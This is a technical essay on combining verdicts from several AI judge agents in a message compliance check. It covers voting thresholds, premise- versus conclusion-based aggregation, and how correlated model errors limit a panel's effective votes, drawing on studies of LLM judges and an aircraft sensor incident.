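Developers therefore have to give up one of the requirements. They could drop anonymity and let one agent decide for all, or drop completeness and let the aggregator leave a statement undecided unless it has very strong support. The accepted statements are guaranteed to be consistent if each needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of statements, counting each statement and its negation as one. Here *k* is 3, so all three agents would have to agree, and the aggregator would decide nothing about this message. List and Pettit warn that most groups with such a rule would get little done. A company could, however, send the undecided cases to a person.

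Universal domain matters less if the agents differ only in strictness. Suppose an odd number of agents can be placed in a single order so that, for every statement, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then always matches the middle agent, so it is as consistent as that agent. The paradox can arise only when agents are strict about different things, as agents 2 and 3 are here.

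### Voting on the conditions or on the conclusion

Giving up systematicity is the most practical choice. In premise-based voting, agents vote on each condition and the code derives the verdict from the results, which gives "violation" in the example. Conclusion-based voting counts only the final verdicts and gives "clear". *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that developers can set up premise-based voting so that its results are always complete and consistent, while conclusion-based voting leaves the conditions undecided.

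Premise-based voting can find a violation that no agent flagged. Suppose the policy splits condition B into an outside recipient and a missing agreement. If each of three agents accepts a different two of the three conditions, all of them clear the message, but each condition has a two-to-one majority.

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared how often the two methods are right by modelling voters who judge each condition correctly with probability *p*, independently of one another and of their answer on the other condition. With three voters, the majority is right about one condition with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 0.896 if *p* is 0.8. Premise-based voting catches every violation for which the majority is right about both conditions, so its recall is 0.896², about 80 percent. In conclusion-based voting, an agent in this model flags a real violation only if it is right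 about both conditions, which has probability 0.64. At least two of the three agents flag the violation about 70 percent of the time.

Premise-based voting's extra recall comes with more false alarms. Suppose each condition holds in one message out of ten, independently of the other, so that 100 of 10,000 messages break the policy. By the same formulas, premise-based voting catches 80 of them and stops 255 clean messages, while conclusion-based voting catches 70 and stops 161. Conclusion-based voting makes fewer errors in total, which fits Bovens and Rabinowicz's finding that it does better when voters are few and less competent, and rarely face a case where both conditions hold. A company that considers a missed violation far worse than a false alarm should still prefer premise-based voting. Premise-based voting is also always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons, and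 it gives people specific findings to contest.

The method needs a policy that divides into separate conditions, so a ban on "inappropriate disclosure" would need redrafting first. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that not every problem can be divided this way, and that premise-based voting may not produce a unique result. The calculation also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is optimistic for agents built on similar models.

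### Judges that pick a side anyway

Agents may not use all of a good format. Xu tested this on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that human annotators have labelled "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". Of the 285 claims, 150 were labelled "conflicting evidence". The judges received the annotators' evidence, so they had both sides without relying on a search.

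A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini decided by majority. On 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7 percent), the panel answered "supported" or "refuted", an error Xu calls Cherry-pick Override. All three judges' votes were readable in 27 of these cases. In 14 of the 27, all three judges had picked the same side, and in the other 13, the majority overrode a judge who had not picked a side. One of the claims was that waving the British flag will result in arrest. The evidence generally refuted it but included an exception: police in Northern Ireland treat some displays of flags as a public order matter. One judge answered "conflicting" and the other two answered "refuted", so the panel's verdict was "refuted", with no mention of the exception.

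Newer models made the same error when they judged alone. Mistral Small 4 made it on 21.3 percent of the conflicting claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0 percent and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0 percent. These rates came from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label, listing situations that call for it and giving three worked examples. With a neutral description of the four labels, the rates rose to between 59 and 64 percent. The panel also picked a side on 6 of the 35 claims labeled "not enough evidence", about the same rate as for conflicting claims.

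Two of the models could often detect the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new session and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. On conflicting claims where the model had picked a side, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted evidence for both sides in 29 of 44 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they answered yes only 7.5 and 11.6 percent of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had fixed in advance, so it remains unknown whether they could detect the conflict. An answer to a direct question also doesn't prove that the model had considered the conflict while choosing its verdict.

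The panel's confidence did not reveal its errors. It averaged 0.902 when the panel wrongly picked a side and 0.933 when it did so correctly, so a threshold that stopped the first group would stop much of the second. Next-word probabilities did not help either, because the models wrote their reasoning before the verdict, and the choice was practically certain by the time they gave it. In a run with gpt-oss-120b, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000.

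Asking the judges to list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four newer models. It stopped gpt-oss-120b from wrongly picking a side in 14 cases and added no false "conflicting" labels. It did the same for GPT-5.6 Terra in 17 cases but added 11 false "conflicting" labels. Separate fields for evidence of a violation and evidence against one are therefore worth testing, but their effect depends on the model.

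Another remedy is to keep the same judges but count their votes differently. When a single "conflicting" vote decided the case, the panel correctly labelled 89.3 percent of the conflicting claims, up from 77.3 percent, but its accuracy on the 100 one-sided claims fell from 78 to 67 percent. The sample contained far more conflicting claims than most companies would see. In a set of 50 conflicting and 950 one-sided cases, the same rates would mean correctly labelling 6 more conflicting cases and replacing about 100 correct verdicts with "conflicting". Whether a "conflicting" vote should outrank the others is a matter for the precedence rules.

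All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which may be unreliable for this class. Xu had two people review 20 claims under a written rubric to prepare for a larger audit, which never took place. They agreed on 10 of the 20 labels. One reviewer found three claims truly conflicting, and the other found two others. A separate reading found 9 of the 20 claims too vague to be true or false, for example because they gave no date. Xu therefore reports no rate confirmed by people. The experiments show that judges depart from the labels and that majority votes erase dissent, but not how often the erased dissent was right.

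### Producing a verdict and authorizing it

Xu argues that a judge should produce the verdict and a separate component should then decide whether the system may act on it, two decisions that systems usually combine. If that component does not approve, the verdict stays on file, and the system can look for more evidence, wait or ask a person. In the message check, an agent could return "clear" while the code blocks the message because the "not examined" field lists the register of agreements.

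Xu tested a simple version in which a model split each claim into parts and marked the evidence for each part as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If the evidence for an important part was mixed, the code changed a one-sided verdict to "conflicting". It then withheld any remaining one-sided verdict whose average confidence was too low. The check for mixed evidence caught 13 of the panel's 28 errors but also flagged 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. The combination of the two checks was not reliably better than a confidence threshold alone when the two methods let through a similar share of verdicts. The case for separation therefore rests mostly on the need for a step that can withhold a verdict without changing it.

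NIST's format is a model for recording the second decision. When an auditor overrides a test result, the record keeps the old result, the new one, the reason, the time and the name of the person who authorized the change. If a compliance officer finds the consultancy's signed agreement in a paper file, the message can go out as "clear", and the record keeps both the agent's flag and the officer's reason.

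## Vote thresholds from one flag to unanimity

The simplest aggregator is a *k*-of-*n* rule, which treats a case as a violation if at least a fixed number *k* of the *n* agents flag it. With *k* = 1 this is the any-flag rule, and with *k* = *n* every agent must flag the case. Majority rule lies in between, for example requiring flags from two of three models in a content moderation system. If the number of agents is even, majority rule needs a way to break ties. A minority veto sets the threshold below half, so that a few agents can overrule the rest.

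### Five agents and 10,000 messages

Suppose each agent flags a real violation with probability *r* and a clean message with probability *f*, and the agents err independently. The chance that exactly *j* of the *n* agents flag a violation is C(*n*, *j*) × *r*^*j* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents from *n*. The panel's recall is the sum of these chances over every count that reaches the threshold:

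recall = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *r*^*j* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *k* to *n*

The same formula with *f* in place of *r* gives the panel's false-alarm rate.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 messages, of which 100 break the policy. Each of the five agents has a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the policy.

| Flags needed | Recall | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
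|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | Fewer than 1 | 2,240 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.969 | 3 | 224 | 30% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.837 | 16 | 11 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.528 | 47 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.168 | 83 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| One agent alone | 0.700 | 30 | 495 | 12% |

Requiring two or three flags catches more violations than a single agent does and raises fewer false alarms. The any-flag rule catches almost everything, but someone has to review about 2,240 harmless messages. Requiring a second flag removes nine tenths of that work and misses about three more violations. Unanimity misses five out of six violations, although each agent alone catches most violations.

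Real panels do worse than this because language models tend to make the same mistakes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found. The choice of threshold still matters a great deal. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. In one collection of policies, a majority of the models confirmed 32 contradictions at 15 companies, but all three agreed on only 12, at 8 companies. The gap between the two rules was wider than the sampling uncertainty.

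### When a majority does worse than one agent

Majority rule improves recall only if the agents each catch more than half of the violations. If each of five agents has a recall of 0.40, the majority's recall is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵, or 0.317. Adding more such agents lowers it further, to 0.213 with 15, because the share of agents that flag a violation settles near 40 percent as the panel grows, and a majority needs more than 50 percent.

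A lower threshold solves this problem. It must be above the share of agents that typically flag a clean message, here 5 percent, and below the share that flag a violation. With five agents, a two-flag rule has a recall of 0.663 and produces 224 false alarms, so it beats a single agent on both measures. With 15 agents and a threshold of four, recall rises to 0.910 and false alarms fall to about 54.

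A good average can hide the same problem. Agents with an average recall of 0.70 may catch nearly all obvious violations but miss most subtle ones, for which a majority vote does more harm than good. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, observed this when they asked the same model the same question several times. Their benchmark contains 2,458 items, each with a long output from an AI system, one requirement, and a human label for whether the output meets it. For a fifth of the items, they took the majority of up to nine answers from each of six models.

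On records of coding agents' work, gpt-oss-120b was usually wrong on 19.8 percent of the requirements. For these, a single answer was right 10.5 percent of the time, a majority of three 6.5 percent, a majority of five 4.4 percent, and a majority of nine never. The nine-vote result is zero by definition, because the researchers used the same nine answers to identify these requirements. The model's overall score, which is better evidence, rose by 0.6 points with three votes but was 3.6 points lower with nine than with one. The other five models gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points from nine votes, and most gains came within the first three to five.

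Different models can reinforce each other's errors in the same way. In one of Xu's tests, where judges had only three labels to choose from, a single judge wrongly picked a side on 84.0 percent of the conflicting claims, and a majority of three judges did so on 88.7 percent. A second dataset showed no such effect.

### A veto by four of fourteen validators

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared vote thresholds on a task where models miss most errors. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high school students. The same models then judged every piece of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid, because it suggested something wrong or referred to code the student had not written.

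Invalid feedback is the equivalent of a violation here. Most validators accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, the highest share, but accepted 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the lowest share.

A majority vote of the validators caught 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. A veto at four votes caught 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback, but both rules missed most of the invalid feedback.

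Lowering the threshold further, to a single flag, could have caught no more than about three quarters of the invalid feedback, because more than a quarter received no flags from any of the 14 validators. It might also have rejected up to 42 percent of the valid feedback, since only about 58 percent had every validator's approval. Requiring all 14 validators to flag an item would have caught just 2 percent of the invalid feedback.

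Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, not to catch as many errors as possible. Four gave the smallest maximum error in that estimate across the six labelled models, 2.8 percentage points. The estimate can be accurate even when many individual decisions are wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other. Suppose 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback are invalid. At its error rates, the veto would accept 52 of these and reject 42 valid ones. It would therefore put the valid share at 93.5 percent, one point above the true 92.5 percent, while getting 94 decisions wrong. A company that wants to stop violations should instead choose its threshold by recall and false alarms.

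Finding the best threshold requires cases with known answers. Jain and colleagues note that they could identify four as the best threshold only because they had human labels. That number may not suit other tasks or newer models.

The researchers' preferred method instead uses the labelled data as an anchor to estimate three quantities together for all models and validators: the share *g* of a model's feedback that is valid, the probability *a* that a validator accepts valid feedback, and the probability *c* that it catches invalid feedback. The validator would be expected to accept a share *ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*) of all the model's feedback. With labels for five models, the maximum error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points. With no labels, it was 15.8 points. The method corrects the estimated total but does not identify which pieces of feedback are invalid, so it cannot replace a voting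 rule for individual messages.

### Votes that never arrive

About 9.7 percent of the validators' judgments in this study were unusable, for example because a validator left out a field or invented a label such as "partially valid". Their effect depended on which votes the rule counted. The majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote counted the same as an objection, and the estimated valid share was off by up to 14.8 points. The researchers then standardized the labels and matched misquoted feedback and line numbers to the originals, which reduced the missing judgments to 3.5 percent and the majority rule's maximum error to 4.8 points.

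The veto counted "invalid" votes, so a missing vote mattered only if it would have been an objection. Repairing the data barely changed the veto's results. A rule requiring ten "valid" votes out of 14 would be equivalent to a veto at five "invalid" votes if every vote arrived. In practice it did worse than the veto, because it treated missing votes as objections and nearly all the feedback was valid.

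The five agents in the message check illustrate both risks. Suppose each independently fails to answer 9.7 percent of the time. If the code counts a missing answer as "clear", recall falls from 0.837 to 0.736 under majority rule, from 0.969 to 0.935 under the two-flag rule, and from 0.998 to 0.993 under the any-flag rule. Recall falls more at higher thresholds because they require more agents to answer. If the code counts a missing answer as a flag, the any-flag rule stops about 5,300 clean messages instead of 2,240, and the two-flag rule stops about 1,490 instead of 224.

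A better approach is to check whether the missing answers could change the outcome. Under a two-flag rule, the case is settled if two agents flag the message, regardless of the other answers, or if four clear it and the fifth times out. But if one agent flags it, three clear it and one times out, the outcome depends on the missing answer, and the code should repeat the request or hold the message.

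The same reasoning shows where an additional check can change the result. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 programs by majority. Replacing a single vote could change the result only when the judges had split four to three, which happened in 16.2 percent of cases. The panel was right in 62.1 percent of these close cases, compared with 82.4 percent overall. When Shu replaced one vote on the winning side of each close split with the result of a short software test, overall accuracy rose to 85.6 percent.

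However, checking only close votes leaves most errors in place. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 occurred when at least five judges agreed. Using the software test alone for every program was more accurate still, at 87.6 percent. It makes sense for a company with a similarly reliable check, such as a search of the register of agreements, to run it on every message if it is cheap enough.

### What the cost of each error implies

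Economists have studied the choice of threshold in how organizations approve projects. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing two reviewers. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project. In a polyarchy, either can approve it alone. If approving a project corresponds to releasing a message, a hierarchy is the any-flag rule, and a polyarchy stops a message only if both agents flag it. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones.

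A polyarchy and a hierarchy differ only in how they treat projects with one approval and one rejection. The polyarchy is better if those projects are worth accepting on average, and the hierarchy is better if they lose money on average.

In the message check, two agents with the rates from the table would disagree on 42 of the 100 violations and on about 940 of the 9,900 clean messages. Holding all of these messages would stop about 22 clean ones for each violation caught. This is worthwhile if a missed violation does more than 22 times as much harm as a false alarm.

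The same test works for five agents, taking each number of flags separately:

| Flags received | Violations | Clean messages | Hold if a missed violation costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2.8 | 2,016 | 711 false alarms |
| Exactly 2 | 13.2 | 212 | 16 false alarms |
| Exactly 3 | 30.9 | 11 | 0.4 false alarms |

Majority rule is therefore best if a missed violation costs between 0.4 and 16 times as much as a false alarm. The two-flag rule is best between 16 and 711 times, and the any-flag rule is best above that. For example, if checking a harmless message costs $5 of someone's time, the two-flag rule is best when a missed violation costs between about $80 and $3,600.

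These limits depend on how common violations are. If 10 percent of messages broke the policy instead of 1 percent, the two-flag rule would be better than a majority once the cost ratio reached about 1.5, and the any-flag rule would be best once it reached about 65. A company that sends only suspicious messages to the panel should therefore use a lower threshold than one that sends everything.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to committees of any size and proved that majority rule is optimal if reviewers make both kinds of error at the same rate and the stakes balance. In the message check, the stakes balance when the number of violations times the harm from missing one equals the number of clean messages times the harm from a false alarm. With 100 violations among 10,000 messages, this means a missed violation does 99 times as much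 harm as a false alarm. If it does more harm than that, and agents miss violations at a higher rate than they flag clean messages, a message should need at least a majority of clears to go out. With the agents in the table, it should need at least four out of five.

Their results also show that when a panel grows, the number of approvals required should rise, but by less than the number of reviewers added, so the number of flags needed to stop a message should rise too. An any-flag rule that works for five agents may be unsuitable for ten, because ten agents with the same individual error rates would raise about 3,970 false alarms. When both kinds of error are equally common, the best rule also moves closer to a majority as the panel grows or its members improve.

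Asking the agents one after another can reduce the number of checks a strict rule needs, because checking can stop at the first flag. The reduction depends on how often flags occur. In a hiring process simulated in *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), three interviewers each had a veto, and applicants needed about 1.45 interviews on average because most failed early. Most messages in the five-agent example are clean and must pass all five agents, so the average is about 4.5 checks per message. Running the agents in sequence also takes longer than running them in parallel. Arbuzov notes that the models of Sah and Stiglitz assume independent errors, as the calculations here do.

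### Majority rule or a low threshold

The best argument for majority rule is that most of the messages it stops are violations. In the table, the share is 88 percent, compared with 30 percent under the two-flag rule and 4 percent under the any-flag rule. This matters most when the system blocks messages without asking anybody.

Majority rule also limits the influence of a single bad agent. An any-flag panel flags at least as many cases as its strictest member. When three models checked responses against OpenAI's specification, for example, the strictest flagged almost half of the responses. Under majority rule, each of those flags would have needed support from another model. This protection is valuable only if the agents catch well over half of the violations the company cares about, including the subtle ones.

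A low threshold is better when agents miss many violations or when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) uses a low threshold for the second reason, to check database queries written by language models. A wrong query can corrupt an analysis unnoticed, whereas a correct query that the panel rejects goes to a person for review. The panel therefore accepts a query only if every judge approves it, which is an any-flag rule for errors.

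Ullah and Serwadda tested every possible committee of one to six models on 492 queries, running each query on ten databases to establish whether it was correct. Some single judges accepted more than 60 percent of the wrong queries. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones, because each additional judge could veto a query. Committees that included the two strongest models were often among the best. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so their results show that the strict rule rejects more correct queries as committees grow, but not whether a somewhat higher threshold for rejection would have been better.

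The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what the system does with a flag. A low threshold is acceptable if one flag only delays a message for a few minutes while somebody looks at the attachment, but the company needs stronger evidence before it permanently blocks the message or starts a disciplinary process. It can also use two thresholds, for instance holding a message after one or two flags but blocking it automatically only after four.

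## Why agreeing agents can be wrong together

The calculations for vote thresholds assumed that agents err independently. The usual argument for asking several voters, Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, makes the same assumption. If each voter independently picks the right one of two answers with a probability *p* above one half, a majority of an odd number of voters is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. With *p* = 0.7, fifteen voters reach 95.0 percent. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses the theorem to explain why at least two people should screen the papers for a literature review, but adds that the errors of language models are probably correlated.

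Agents are independent here if, given the true answer, one agent's mistake on a message doesn't make another agent more likely to be wrong about that message. Two good agents can meet this condition and still agree on most messages, because both are usually right. Agents that share training data or a prompt, or that lack the same document, can easily violate this condition.

### Counting effective votes

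A panel's effective votes are the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as its correlated members. To calculate them, a developer needs cases with known answers. The developer records a 1 for each case an agent gets wrong and a 0 for each case it gets right. The developer then computes the correlation between every pair of agents' records and takes the mean, ρ.

The formula comes from survey statistics. If each agent's errors have variance *v*, the average error of *n* agents on a case has variance *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) / *n*. For *m* independent agents, it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives:

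effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

When the mean correlation between judges, ρ, is 0, each judge counts as a full vote, and when it is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. Five judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391), or about 1.95, effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the total can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.56 here. A hundred such judges would have only 2.52 effective votes.

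Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models judge the same pairs of answers several times. On one benchmark, the errors of repeated runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five runs of one of these models are therefore equivalent to 1.0 to 1.4 independent votes. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

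### A blind spot shared by all five agents

In the example with 10,000 messages, five agents each caught 70 of the 100 violations. Now suppose that 20 of the violations are invisible to all of them, for instance because the personal data is in a scanned attachment that none can read. Each agent independently catches 87.5 percent of the other 80. Its recall is then 0.80 × 0.875, which is still 0.70, so tests of the individual agents would give the same score as before. The panel's recall changes considerably:

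| Flags needed | Recall with independent errors | Recall with the blind spot | Violations missed with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.800 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.799 | 20 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.837 | 0.787 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.703 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.410 | 59 |

No threshold can raise recall above 0.80. Switching from a majority to the any-flag rule catches about one more violation but raises false alarms from 11 to about 2,240, if false alarms remain independent. The blind spot also changes which threshold is best. With it, the two-flag rule beats a majority only if a missed violation is worse than about 177 false alarms, compared with 16 without it.

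The blind spot makes unanimous clears much less reliable. In each batch of 10,000 messages, the five agents all clear about 7,660 clean ones, with or without the blind spot. If their errors are independent, they also all clear a violation about once every four batches. With the blind spot, they all clear 20 violations in every batch, and the verdicts don't distinguish these from the clean messages. Somebody would have to audit the unanimously cleared messages to find them.

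The effective-votes formula reflects this problem but doesn't fully describe it. The probability that two agents both miss a violation is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125², or 0.2125, compared with 0.09 if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.58, which gives the panel 1.5 effective votes.

However, panels with the same correlation can have different limits on recall. A correlation of 0.391 could come from a blind spot covering about 14 percent of violations, which would limit the any-flag rule to a recall of 0.86. It could also come from violations that vary smoothly in difficulty, with few that no agent can detect. Yang, Hou and Yang used the second kind of model, a beta-binomial, and it predicted the accuracy of repeated votes to within two percentage points. In that model, the any-flag rule would have a recall of 0.93. A company should therefore calculate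 the correlation and also count the known violations that every agent missed.

### Two frozen sensors against a working one

Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem with sensors. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829 was climbing after leaving Bilbao for Munich. The Airbus A321 had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wings. If this angle is too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Two of the sensors had frozen in place, and the flight computers rejected the working third sensor because its reading differed too much from theirs, as AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports.

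Using the wrong readings, the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not about to happen. Ordinary movements of the control stick could not stop the descent, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. The pilots regained control only after they switched off two of the three units that process air data, which put the flight controls into a mode without this stall protection. Nobody was hurt in the incident, which Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, described in its *Interim Report* (2015).

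Discarding the reading that disagrees with the others works if only one sensor fails. Here two sensors failed in the same way, so the rule discarded the correct reading. An aggregator that ignores any flag raised by only one agent has the same weakness. For example, it can discard a correct flag from the only agent that searched the register of agreements.

### Nine judges on sentence pairs

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how far language models are from making independent errors. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

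The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates on easier and harder pairs but voted independently of the others, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8 percent. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need labelled cases to identify that judge.

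All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 90.9 percent of these labels were correct. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time. Unanimous labels were therefore more reliable, but they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, far more than the roughly 0.02 percent expected if the judges had erred independently.

More complex ways to combine the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone, reached 70.7 percent, slightly less than a plain majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled cases reached 72.2 percent. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed about 21 percent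 of the gap on one dataset but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on another. Weighting cannot recover the correct answer when every judge is wrong, which happened on 51 of the 1,000 pairs.

### What sentence pairs reveal about policy checks

Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is somewhat like deciding whether a message meets a written condition. The result also held on RewardBench, a different kind of task in which judges choose the better of two answers, where the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

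But many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a judge that disagrees with the human majority on such a pair may have a defensible minority reading. On the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, an average of about 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, though, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

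The judges also all read the same short text and could not look anything up, whereas compliance agents may have different tools and so make different mistakes. The correlation of 0.391 covers errors of every kind, but a company may care mainly about missed violations. Effective votes in the experiment ranged from 1.85 to 2.40 depending on which label was correct, so a company should calculate the correlation separately for violations and clean messages.

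The kind of question probably matters too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models checked whether a review had found a given error from a known list, and agreement between pairs of models was 0.90 to 0.93 on machine learning papers. When models had to decide whether some other criticism was justified, agreement was 0.37 to 0.53. These figures measure agreement, not shared error, but they are a reason to be careful about applying results from one kind of question to the other. Searching a register for a signed agreement resembles the first task, and deciding whether a risk is "significant" resembles the second.

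### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

Peer review is closer to a compliance check, because reviewers search a long document for problems. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared human reviewers with eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi, on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human reviewer's did. But all eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors.

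Pooling the weaknesses that the models listed works like an any-flag rule, since a weakness counts if even one model mentions it. Even with pooling, the eight models missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This is a strict test, however, because it gives the models no credit for weaknesses that only they found, and human reviewers can raise mistaken objections. The validators that Jain and colleagues tested shared a similar blind spot.

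As the models went through the later stages of review (the authors' rebuttal, a discussion and a final decision), their views moved together and the shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that, in the same study, nine models acting as decision-makers unanimously disagreed with the conference on 11.2 percent of papers when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human reviews. Some of this difference is expected because the human reviews had informed the conference's decisions.

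The individual reviews may still have been good. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Similarly, a company could have five excellent compliance agents and learn very little from the last three that the first two hadn't already told it.

### Models from other companies

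Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the mean error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel.

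Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found correlated errors among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Sharing a provider or an architecture increased the correlation. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so replacing every agent with a better model could make the panel less diverse.

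Some pairs of models have much more independent errors than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of 0.161, which gives the pair 1.72 effective votes, compared with 1.25 for Gemini and Claude. A developer has to measure these differences because company names don't predict them. Low correlation alone doesn't justify adding a model, since a model that guesses at random also has uncorrelated errors.

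Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts that highlighted the weaknesses the panel had missed, and instructions against conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Mixing models can even make judgments less independent if the agents talk to each other. Aiello (2026) found in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that agents often gave up their first judgment after reading one dissenting answer and its explanation. Some pairings of models strengthened this tendency and others weakened it, and neither a model's size nor its certainty reliably predicted which model would persuade the other.

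### Other information and other kinds of check

Five models from five companies will all miss personal data in a scan if none of them can read scans. Suppose 20 of 100 violations are hidden in scanned attachments, and a developer gives one of the five agents a tool for reading scans. If that agent then catches half of the 20, the panel's recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90 under the any-flag rule. Under majority rule, the panel still misses all 20 because the other four agents outvote it.

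The tool would do better to pass the text of those ten scans to all five agents. If each agent also catches 87.5 percent of these violations, recall under majority rule rises from 0.787 to 0.886. Giving the agents different instructions does not replace giving them new facts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, at 2.15 to 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

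A conventional program can add a different kind of check because it doesn't fail for the same reasons as a language model. *PaperAnchor* (2026) shows the need for one, using 60 scientific papers in which researchers altered five numbers to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews from each of three Claude models quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. When the researchers removed the experiments and all the tables, scores fell by about 6 points out of 100 for Opus, about 2.5 for Sonnet and not at all for Haiku. A program that recalculates the numbers from the original data doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment of how much an error matters. In the message check, code could search the register of agreements directly, much as Shu replaced a judge's vote with a software test.

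A separate check can miss the same errors as the agents if it relies on the same list of facts. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a group of agents that write and check scientific papers, reports this problem with an auditor that compares each sentence with a list of claims. If a claim on the list is too broad, the auditor accepts an equally broad sentence. People who checked five finished papers, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single agent, found only one wrong number among 618. Claims that went beyond what the experiments had covered were more common, and they were no rarer in ScientistCrew's papers than in the single agent's. For the same reason, a program that checks whether agents read every attachment should get the list of attachments from the mail server, not from the agents' reports.

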